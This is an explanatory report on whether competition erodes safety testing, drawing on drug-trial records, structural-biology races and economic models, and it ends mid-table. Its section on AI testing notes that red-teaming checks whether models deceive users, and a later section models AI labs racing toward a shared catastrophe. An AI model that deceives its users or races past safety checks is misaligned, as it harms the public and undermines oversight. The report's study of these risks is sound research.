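# Does Competitive Racing Degrade Safety Testing? Evidence from Drug Development and What It Implies for AI Developers

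## How drugs and AI models are tested, and where rivalry could weaken the tests

In a technology race, several firms develop competing products at the same time, and the first to reach the market gains an advantage. Economists have often asked whether such races make firms spend too much on research. Another question is whether races make firms test their products less well. This question has some urgency because several AI companies release models of similar ability within months of one another, and each decides largely for itself how much safety testing is enough.

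There is little data so far on whether competition weakens AI safety testing, because developers test in different ways and publish only part of what they find. Drug development has much more data because companies register their trials, with start dates, sizes and planned measurements, and regulators publish approvals, warnings and withdrawals. From these records, a researcher can work out how long a company tested a drug, what it measured, how close its nearest rival was and what happened to patients afterwards. The big difference from AI is that no company may sell a new drug until a government agency accepts the evidence.

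### The path of a drug

In the United States, that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before testing a new drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal toxicity results, manufacturing details and trial plans, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The trials then run in three phases. The typical figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
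|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20–100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | More safety data, first signs of benefit | About 33% |
| III | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Whether the drug works; most of the safety data | About 25–30% |

Companies often run several trials within a phase, which lengthens testing. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, puts the total at six to seven years, and *Timelines of translational science* gives an average of 9.4 years for 102 drugs approved between 2010 and 2014. The company then applies to sell the drug. A standard FDA review takes ten months, and a priority review takes six.

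The approval decision rests mainly on the pivotal trials, which are usually large and run late in development. In its guide, the FDA asks for two, but *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) cites a count in which only 50 to 60 percent of approvals had two or more. The company has considerable freedom in designing these trials. It can ask the FDA for advice at any point but does not have to follow it. A company in a hurry can therefore choose a smaller or shorter trial that will still pass.

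A trial's size limits which harms it is likely to reveal. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000 and a phase III trial gives it to 1,500 people, the chance that none of them suffers liver failure is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,500, or about 74 percent. If only 750 people take the drug, the chance rises to 86 percent. Length matters too, because a one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes two years of use to appear.

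An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures to judge the drug. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* separates clinical outcomes (how patients feel and function, and how long they live) from surrogate endpoints, which stand in for them. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke because many trials with different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. The FDA may also grant accelerated approval based on surrogates that have a strong rationale but limited clinical data, with a later trial to confirm the benefit. Surrogates were the basis for 45 percent of the FDA's new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012.

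Surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure are attractive because a trial that measures blood pressure needs fewer patients and less time than one that counts strokes. But a company that stops at the surrogate has also followed fewer people for side effects, and for a shorter time, so the choice of endpoint affects the evidence about safety as well as benefit.

Monitoring continues after approval, through phase IV studies of several thousand patients and reports of adverse effects. If a serious harm emerges, the FDA can require a boxed warning, the strongest safety warning on a US drug label. The FDA reserves it for a drug's most serious risks, according to the University of Connecticut's pharmacy school (UConn, 2026). Some drugs carry one from the start, but *Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools*, by two FDA staff members (Marks and Weiss, 2010), reports that the FDA more commonly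 adds it later, once reports of harm arrive. The timing helps in judging the tests, because a warning on the first label usually means that someone found the harm before sale, while one added years later means that the trials missed or understated it. The most drastic outcome is a safety withdrawal, the removal of an approved drug from the market because of harm.

### How developers test AI models

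AI developers test a model mostly by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. Testing before release, called pre-deployment evaluation, covers dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. It also covers behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests or deceives its users. Developers use sets of questions with known answers, simulated environments in which the model acts on its own, and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Experiments that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not are closer to a clinical trial, but they are slower and rarer than the other tests.

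The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. It reports the results in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators sometimes get access before release. The work usually takes weeks, not years. In the United States no agency has to approve the model, and there is no equivalent of phases I to III. There is also no minimum evidence standard, the least testing an outside authority will accept before sale, so the company selling the model decides when it has tested enough.

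### From rivalry to harm

The worry about races is that when a company learns a rival is close, it will spend less time on trials or pick a weaker design, with fewer patients, shorter follow-up or a surrogate endpoint. The evidence at approval would then be poorer, so some harms would go unnoticed and more patients would suffer them after release.

Any of these steps can fail to happen. A company that has fallen behind may give up instead of hurrying. One that hurries may pay for more hospitals to take part, and so enrol the same number of patients sooner without losing any evidence. The FDA may turn down a weak application. And a lightly tested drug may turn out to be safe, in which case the shortcut gets it to patients earlier without harming them.

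Trial length, endpoint strength and safety after approval can each be used to check a different point in this chain. Trial length is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a short trial may only reflect quick enrolment. Endpoint strength is a more direct measure of the quality of the evidence. Safety after approval is the outcome that ultimately matters, but the data on it are noisy. A widely used drug generates more reports of harm than an equally dangerous one that few people take, so Chandra and colleagues count adverse events per user.

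Speed and novelty can also each produce the pattern one would expect from rivalry. Companies can finish trials early for reasons unrelated to competitors. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the breakthrough therapy designation, a US status that brings intensive advice from senior regulators, cut clinical development time by 23 percent with no measurable loss of safety. A first-in-class drug, the first to work by a given biological mechanism, exposes patients to whatever harms that mechanism carries, and its maker has no predecessor to learn from. If first-in-class drugs receive more boxed warnings than follow-on drugs, the later ones with the same mechanism, the reason may be novelty rather than haste.

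DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, found that 80 percent of the first drugs in their classes had a priority rating from the FDA, against about a third of the follow-on drugs. A simple comparison of first and later drugs therefore mixes the effects of winning a race with those of novelty and quick review. It is more informative to compare similar drugs that differed in how close their nearest rival was in the race.

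### Do drug companies race?

All this assumes that companies work on similar drugs at the same time. But a common view of follow-on drugs is that one company makes a breakthrough and others copy it once it has succeeded. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston, has tested that view against development records.

DiMasi and Paquette studied 72 classes of drugs whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998. The drugs in each class had a similar structure or mechanism and the same main use. Only 3 percent of follow-on drugs had reached phase III before the first approval in classes that opened in the 1960s, compared with 67 percent in classes that opened between 1995 and 1998, though the later figure is based on just 21 drugs. Quite often, the first drug approved in a class had not been the first to enter human trials. The median time between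 the first and second approvals in a class fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s.

A later Tufts study covers 40 drug classes whose first drug was approved between 1998 and 2011. For the classes that opened from 2005 on, Applied Clinical Trials (2015), a trade journal, reported that 90 percent of later drugs had started phase I somewhere in the world, or filed for US permission to begin trials, before the first drug was approved. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that 83 percent had reached phase II by then and 57 percent had reached phase III. Applied Clinical Trials also reported that the first drug's median lead fell from 4.7 years in classes that opened in 1998–2004 to 2.3 years in those that opened in 2005–2011. The journal version of the study, *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy,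 2016), gives a median of 2.7 years across 43 classes.

The fall from 4.7 to 2.3 years is probably overstated. The Tufts researchers seem to have counted later drugs only up to 2014, so a class that opened in 2010 had about four years to gain a second member, and the median leaves out any slower followers. The same cut-off inflates the 90 percent figure. Human trials take six years or more, so a drug that entered them after a first approval in 2010 could hardly have been approved by 2014. From 1998 to 2011, a period that leaves more time for slow followers to appear, the share was still 66 percent.

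The earlier study is less open to this objection. DiMasi and Paquette allowed at least five years for followers to appear, then searched for similar drugs still in development and found few. But the two studies' figures don't form one continuous trend. The earlier study has a median lead of 1.2 years for the late 1990s, while the later one starts at 4.7 years, presumably because the researchers selected or defined their classes differently. Each trend is therefore safer to read on its own. Crowding also seems to have increased since then, at least in cancer. *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the share of approvals with a new mechanism fell from 38 percent in 2009 to 12 percent in 2020.

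Companies can work on similar drugs at the same time without racing in the strict sense, which would mean responding to what the others did. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?*, looked for such responses in internal data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies. After accounting for events that affected every company, they found that spending at one was only weakly correlated with spending at the others. A company's research also went better when its rivals' research went well, which they took as a sign that companies learn from one another. They did not think this ruled out strategic behaviour, and their data cover drug discovery, whereas the temptation to trim a test would come later, closer to launch. Some managers also told DiMasi and Paquette that they now cared less about winning the race than about having the best drug in the class. The overlap in trials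 is well established, but how companies react to it needs separate evidence.

### What being first is worth

A company has more reason to hurry if arriving early pays. Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, studied 50 drugs that US and French regulators had mostly judged to be little or no improvement on earlier ones, so that differences in quality would not explain the differences in sales. For the second drug in a class they estimated:

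peak market share = 0.23 + 0.46 × (share of promotional spending) − 0.009 × (quarters of delay) − 0.06 (if a third drug follows)

A second drug that arrives two years late, accounts for 53 percent of promotional spending (the average for second drugs) and later faces a third competitor would peak at a 34 percent market share (0.23 + 0.24 − 0.07 − 0.06). Each further quarter of delay lowers that peak by another 0.9 percentage points. A typical third drug peaks at 17 percent and a fourth at 12. The sample is small, with only 29 second drugs, and Régnier worked for the drug company Novartis. Ridley's explanation, in Fuqua School of Business' *New Research Predicts Market Share for Drug Makers*, is that patients with chronic diseases stay on a drug for a long time and have little reason to switch to a similar one.

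Older work supports the same conclusion. *Order of Market Entry*, a 1995 review, gives a rule of thumb for anti-ulcer drugs in which each later drug's share is the first drug's share divided by the square root of its order of entry. Under this rule, the second drug gets about 71 percent of the first drug's share, and the third gets about 58 percent.

In the doctoral dissertation *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, Yan (2018) found that across 213 US drugs, the first in a market held a share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers over five years. But followers that arrived within two years showed no significant disadvantage, and beyond two years the disadvantage grew with the delay. Yan attributes this to new markets taking about two years to approach peak sales, so a quick follower can still reach doctors who have not settled on a drug. Régnier and Ridley,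 by contrast, found a loss for every quarter of delay. The results may differ because Yan included followers that were better than the first drug, although the estimates do adjust for side effects and drug interactions. If Yan is right, the advantage comes from arriving while the market is still forming, and a company a few months behind has less to fear than one that might miss the two-year mark.

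Drug companies also pay for faster review. Under a US programme, a company that develops a treatment for a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher that cuts the FDA's review of another drug from ten months to about six. The company can sell the voucher, and one sold for $350 million in August 2015. That price includes more than the value of beating a rival, since a company with no competitors would also pay to start selling four months sooner.

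*Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a 2017 review, treats the advantage of launching first as a reason competing companies speed up. That is plausible, but a company can also lose sales if a drug's harm comes to light after launch. Yan, Matthew Higgins and Chirantan Chatterjee found that demand fell by an average of 16.9 percent within two years of a change to the safety information on a drug's label. A company tempted to cut a trial short has to weigh that possible loss against the sales it would gain by launching early.

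## Models and measurements of rushing in a race

### The basic trade-off

A developer that tests for longer learns more about its product, but it also gives a rival more time to finish first. A small model makes it possible to calculate when the developer should stop. Suppose that it tests for m years and that the quality of the finished product, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m/τ)

Early testing adds a lot to quality and later testing adds less. The constant τ (tau) sets the pace: after τ years, quality has reached 0.63. Meanwhile, the rival finishes at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year, so the chance that it has still not finished after m years is e^(−λm). If only the first to finish earns anything, and its earnings are proportional to quality, the developer can expect to earn

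e^(−λm) × (1 − e^(−m/τ))

As testing goes on, the first factor shrinks at the proportional rate λ. The second factor grows at the proportional rate 1/(τ(e^(m/τ) − 1)), which starts high and dwindles. The developer does best to stop when the two rates are equal, which happens at

m* = τ ln(1 + 1/(λτ))

Putting m* into the formula for quality gives 1/(1 + λτ). Quality is therefore lower when the rival is closer (a higher λ) and when testing is slower (a higher τ).

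In this example, τ = 2 years. A distant rival with λ = 0.1 needs ten years on average to finish, and a close rival with λ = 0.5 needs two.

| | Testing time | Quality | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival (λ = 0.1) | 3.58 years | 0.83 | 70% |
| Close rival (λ = 0.5) | 1.39 years | 0.50 | 50% |
| Close rival, quality of at least 0.8 required | 3.22 years | 0.80 | 20% |

The last row adds an outside authority that rejects any product with quality below 0.8, much as the FDA rejects weak applications. Reaching 0.8 takes 2 ln 5, or 3.22 years. The developer with the distant rival would test for longer than that anyway, so the minimum doesn't affect it. The developer with the close rival would prefer to stop at 1.39 years because its expected earnings only fall after that point, so it stops as soon as it reaches the minimum. Someone who compared the two developers would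 now find quality of 0.83 and 0.80 and might conclude that rivalry hardly matters, although the gap would be 0.33 without the minimum.

These numbers are invented, and the model omits several things. Its developer loses nothing if the product later hurts someone, whereas a real company has reason to test for longer because it may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The model also fixes the number of rivals, but promising projects attract more of them, and a strict minimum may deter some. In the example, the minimum cuts the developer's expected earnings from 0.25 to 0.16, which might not cover the cost of starting. The 20 percent chance of finishing first is too low, though, if the rival has to meet the same minimum. The runner-up also earns nothing in the model, which is harsher than most real races.

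### Rushing among structural biologists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, built a fuller model of this trade-off and tested it on scientists who compete to publish first. Each scientist in the model decides how much to invest in starting a project, and more investment makes a successful start more likely. A scientist who gets started then decides how long to work before publishing, without knowing how far the competitor has got. The finished work is worth P × Q(m), where P is the project's potential (roughly, how much acclaim it could bring) and Q(m) is the quality of the work, as before. The scientist chooses m to maximise

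e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × (winner's share) + (1 − π) × (runner-up's share)]

where r is the rate at which the scientist discounts future rewards and π is the probability of winning, which falls as m rises.

Scientists in this model rush more when the winner's share is much larger than the runner-up's, when competitors tend to start at about the same time, and when a competitor is more likely to exist. Because scientists invest more in projects with high potential, those projects attract the most competition. The model therefore implies that scientists do their most careless work on the most important questions.

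Testing this requires a field where outsiders can measure the quality of work separately from its importance. Hill and Stein chose structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. To find a shape, a scientist usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Extra time can improve both the crystals and the fit of the model.

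The archive has three useful measures of quality. Resolution is the smallest distance that can be distinguished in the X-ray data, in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 angstroms, individual atoms are visible, and above 4 their positions are meaningless. R-free measures how badly the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside for checking. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63. Ramachandran outliers are parts of the protein's backbone that bend at implausible angles, which usually means a mistake. The archive's software calculates or checks all three measures, so scientists cannot make their work look better than it is. Hill and Stein combined the measures into one index, expressed in standard deviations.

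Competition was harder to measure. The archive keeps a new structure secret until its release, which is usually close to publication. Hill and Stein counted a race when one team had already uploaded its structure by the time another team's near-identical one was released. About 8 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories qualified. But a scientist may also rush because of a competitor who gave up early or never existed, and the archive does not record such cases. For most of the analysis, Hill and Stein therefore compared proteins by potential. They estimated it by predicting citations from facts known before the work began, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

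They had 16,215 proteins whose structure an ordinary laboratory had been the first to solve. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th:

| | High potential compared with low potential |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 3.8 percentage points higher (from about 6%) |
| Time from X-ray data to upload | About 2.5 months shorter (from about 1.8 years) |
| Quality index | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

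To test whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, a strong predictor of quality, and the effect shrank by only a tenth. Individual senior scientists also produced lower-quality structures for high-potential proteins than for low-potential ones, so the effect was not just due to careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins.

### Scientists with less reason to race

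Size may not capture everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein's best check for this uses structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier. These groups care less about publishing first, and only 19 percent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83 percent of those from ordinary laboratories. If high-potential proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both kinds of laboratory.

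Ordinary laboratories and structural genomics groups did work of about the same quality on proteins with low potential. As potential rose, the ordinary laboratories worked faster, while the structural genomics groups took slightly longer. Quality fell in both, but much more in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups' trends to competition. By that measure, competition shortened the work on high-potential proteins by about four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

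The estimate of 0.4 is probably better than 0.7, because the structural genomics groups' own quality also fell with potential, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over the same range. This suggests that important proteins are somewhat harder in ways not explained by their size. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 cautious, since the structural genomics groups do publish some of their work and may feel a little competition.

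The comparison also helps separate the effects of rivalry from those of speed. The structural genomics groups finished more than a year sooner than the ordinary laboratories on average, mainly because they often skipped writing an article, and their structures were no worse. Finishing early does not reliably indicate low quality when the time saved comes from something other than the work itself. Similarly, a drug company that finishes a trial early because it recruited patients faster has not necessarily tested the drug less carefully.

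The theory fits less well with what Hill and Stein found when they looked directly at the structures that ended in a race. Scientists had finished these about five months sooner, but the quality was almost the same as that of other structures. Hill and Stein suggest that a recorded race is a noisy measure of how much competition the scientists expected, and noise makes effects look smaller. That is reasonable, but noise should also have hidden the effect on speed, which was clear. Luck may also explain the result. The sample includes only the first structure released for each protein, so the raced structures are the winners', and a team may have won because its crystals happened to be good.

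To get around the noise, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins have more medical uses and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race. Scientists solved their structures about two months faster, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower, even though human proteins are, if anything, slightly simpler. A 3.3-point rise in the chance of a race seems too small to cause such a drop. Either the recorded races are only a small part of the competition scientists feel, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

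### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a random half that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and told the rest that probably nobody was. The first group said they would finish in 11 months on average, and the second group said 17.

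They also said which checks they would do before submitting the work, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their analysis. Competition affected these answers much less, with an index of six checks falling by only 3.4 percent, although repeating the main experiment and running additional ones each fell by between 5 and 10 percent. The biologists may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. But if their answers are roughly honest, most of the six months would come from working harder or putting other projects aside and only a little from checking less, so project length alone would exaggerate the damage.

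Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses. Researchers in every field said they would finish sooner if they had a competitor. Ten of the 11 estimates of a competitor's effect on checking were negative, nine of them statistically significant. Judging by researchers' own predictions, rushing is probably not limited to structural biology.

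### What the rushing cost

A slightly imprecise protein structure may be good enough for understanding what the protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein takes more precision. One rule of thumb calls for a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss the resolution threshold, and 45 percent miss the R-free threshold. Hill and Stein found that fewer drugs target proteins whose structures miss these thresholds.

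Other scientists often solve the same protein again with better results, closing about three quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But a poor crystal is hard to build on, so the second team usually has to start almost from scratch, which costs more than if the first team had taken its time. The first improvement takes 3.1 years on average to appear.

Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. They counted the structures that scientists had solved again and multiplied by the cost of solving one:

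| | $80,000 per structure | $120,000 per structure | $160,000 per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,963 repeats (full improvement in quality) | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 54,816 repeats (all repeated structures) | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |

The lower row is a weak estimate of the cost of racing because it includes repeats that did not improve on the original. The upper row is more convincing, though scientists would surely have redone some structures even in a less competitive field. For comparison, the main US structural genomics programme cost nearly $1 billion over 15 years.

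Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding such races. A team that had crystallised a protein would announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone, so the team could finish the work without hurrying. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

### How much the runner-up loses

How much a scientist should hurry depends on the penalty for coming second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that penalty by comparing winners and losers in 1,611 of these late races. Both teams had finished their work before either structure was released, and the order of release was hard to predict from the teams' records, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of losing.

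The penalty for losing a race was moderate. The losing paper was 2.6 percent less likely to appear in a journal and 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It received 21 percent fewer citations, which left it with 44 percent of the two papers' total. A team's reputation could matter more than finishing first. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, the winner received only 47 percent of the two papers' citations.

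Structural biologists overestimate both their risk of being beaten to publication and the citations they would lose. Hill and Stein asked 915 of them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, they put the chance of being beaten at about 27 percent, but the true figure was 8 percent for comparable projects and 3 percent for all projects. They also expected a beaten paper to get only 41 citations for every 100 that the winner got, when the real number was about 79.

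The small model from the start of this section shows how much such beliefs could matter. Suppose the runner-up earns a fraction s of what a winner would earn for work of the same quality. Expected earnings become

[s + (1 − s)e^(−λm)] × Q(m)

With the close rival (λ = 0.5, τ = 2), the best testing time now depends heavily on s:

| Runner-up's reward | Testing time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 years | 0.50 |
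| 25% of the winner's | 2.20 years | 0.67 |
| 41% (what biologists expect) | 3.76 years | 0.85 |
| 79% (what they actually get) | No limit | Approaches 1 |

In the last row, the developer never wants to stop testing, because the loss from coming second is too small to justify releasing anything unfinished. This is an artefact of the model, which includes no other cost of waiting. A real developer has wages to pay and would rather have its income sooner. Still, people who overestimate the penalty for losing will cut more corners than the true penalty warrants, and accurate information might slow them down at little cost. It is less clear whether drug companies make the same mistake, since they employ analysts to forecast this penalty. If they use the old rule of thumb for anti-ulcer drugs, that the second drug gets 71 percent of the first one's market share, they have only a moderate reason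 to rush.

### Harm that falls on everyone

A scientist who publishes a poor structure mostly wastes other scientists' time. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, and its maker loses sales once the harm is discovered. Models of AI races usually involve a worse outcome, an accident that harms every competitor and the public. An early and influential example is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which the value of finishing first weakens each team's incentive to be safe.

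Shared harm makes the trade-off worse. Suppose three AI labs are racing and a catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. A lab that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving earlier, but it also adds to the danger, and two thirds of the added loss to the industry falls on its rivals. Each lab therefore accepts risks that the three together would refuse, and the calculation leaves out the public's losses.

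Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces the danger. A lab that advances more slowly therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches a given level of capability.

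The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee a win.

Gan then works out how much safety an extra month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If a common rule sets one pace for all the labs, the only cost of delay is that income arrives later, so the labs accept the month if it cuts the hazard by at least

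r = 0.25 percent

where r is the monthly discount rate. A lab racing against N − 1 others requires a cut of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3 percent

Here κ (kappa) is how much a lead improves a lab's odds, 7.5 percent a month, and π now stands for the prize's share of the industry's value. N multiplies the discount rate because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. The second term is the chance of taking the prize from a rival. Racing labs therefore reject delays that would be well worthwhile for the industry.

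| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ to make the model reproduce a race at that speed. The model's contribution is the comparison with the other rows. The common rule lowers a starting risk of 25 percent to 3.8 percent, which is still a relative reduction of about 85 percent. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

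The benefit of delay also depends heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Without that growth, a slower pace would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, so racing labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it. Similarly, a longer drug trial is worthwhile only if someone learns something from the extra time.

The prize for speed and the shared harm magnify each other, so it is hard to say which does more damage. When Gan removes the prize first, over 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears, but the prize accounts for only 39 percent of it if the shared-harm problem is removed first. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the shared harm matters slightly more on average.

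In Gan's model, voluntary restraint by one of the three labs reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as applying the common rule to all of them. If one lab slows to the rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Requiring more safety work also helps, but the labs respond by racing faster. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

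In Gan's model, the labs' own safety effort is fixed, so they do damage only by moving too fast for safety research to keep up. The model is therefore about the pace of development, and it does not directly show whether competitors would test a finished AI system less. Not all models of this kind predict that labs will race regardless of the danger. In one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which Gan describes briefly, two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

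### Racing for money in an experiment

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in a race with safety at stake. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired the players and asked each to imagine running one of two companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

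Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. Raising it to 90 percent made no further difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned the comparison between 60 and 90 percent in advance and added the 10 percent group later. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured by their choice among gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

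The rules help explain why a 90 percent risk had so little effect. The risk of a setback grew with the amount of unsafe play, but even the smallest lead won the whole prize. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the average length, and your rival always plays Safe. If you also play Safe throughout, you tie and earn 59 points. If you play Unsafe once, you win outright, and your risk of a setback is only 10 percent (a ninth of 90). Your expected earnings rise to about 99 points. So even with the highest penalty, you do better by being slightly less safe than a safe rival.

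The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. In the simpler of the statistical models, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players may have been responding to their rivals, but Fernández Domingos and Han caution against inferring causation, since each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to play Unsafe next. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two models used to test it, and barely so (p = 0.048). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for it only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.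 For now, it is only an interesting hypothesis to test on real companies.

A more basic limitation is that every player had a rival. The experiment varied the penalty for unsafe play but not the competition, so it cannot show whether people would have been safer without a race. Because players bore all the risk of their own choices, the experiment also did not test the shared harm in Gan's model.

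Tiokhin and Derex (2019) studied the effect of competition more directly, in a laboratory experiment. Hill and Stein cite it as a test of whether competing researchers settle for smaller samples because large ones take longer to collect. That choice is closer to the one a drug company makes when it decides how many patients to enrol. Hill and Stein's own survey also varied competition at random, but respondents said what they would do in an imaginary project, with no money or reputation at risk.

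## How drug trials change when a rival gains ground

Drug companies compete with real money at stake, and the US trial registry records much of what they do. But comparing diseases that many companies work on with diseases that few work on would provide only weak evidence about the effect of rivalry. Companies choose a disease because the market is large or the science looks promising, and these factors can also affect how they design trials. Some diseases are also harder to study than others, regardless of how many companies work on them.

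### A rival's good news as a natural experiment

Economists study what companies working on the same disease do when a rival suddenly gains ground. They have used approvals that follow a priority review, which the FDA reserves for drugs likely to be significant improvements, and breakthrough therapy designations, which it grants when early trials suggest that a drug is substantially better than existing treatments. In both cases the FDA judges one company's drug on its merits. The company's competitors don't choose the event or its date, so a change in their behaviour afterwards is more likely to be a response to it.

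The usual way to estimate the effect of a rival's approval is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in diseases without such an approval from the change in diseases with one. In an invented example, 46 percent of trials in a disease report their results on time before a rival's approval and 39 percent do so afterwards, a fall of seven percentage points. In diseases without such an approval, the share falls by two points over the same years, from 44 to 42 percent. The estimated effect of the approval is then a fall of five points.

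The method gives misleading results if the two groups of diseases were already on different trends, or if companies saw the event coming and reacted early. Researchers look for both problems by checking whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. A harder problem is that good news for a rival changes more than the level of competition. If the rival's drug works by an unusual mechanism, everyone else learns from its success that the mechanism is promising. Patients also gain a better treatment, which makes some of them less willing to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

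The timing also differs from the races in the models. Once the FDA approves a rival's drug, a competitor with a similar drug can no longer be first, though it may still want to be an early second. A breakthrough designation usually comes while the leading drug is still in trials, so it is closer to when a company learns that a rival is about to win.

### Weaker designs after a rival's approval

*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on the quality of trials. It studies phase II and III trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. The main test uses about 79,000 observations, all from companies' trials. Each observation pairs a trial with a disease, so a trial that covers two diseases counts twice.

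Kao compared trials that began after a rival's priority-review approval in the same disease with trials in diseases that had not yet had such an approval. The estimates adjust for permanent differences between diseases, the trial's year, phase, length and size, the number of patients with the disease, and the company's experience.

To measure trial design, Kao counted the trials that were randomised, those that were double-blind, those that were both, and those that had an active control. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new drug, so the company cannot give it mainly to the healthier ones. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. A trial with an active control compares the new drug with an existing treatment, not just with a placebo.

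| Design feature | Share of trials with it | Fall after a rival's approval | 95% confidence interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 92.1% | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 2.9 |
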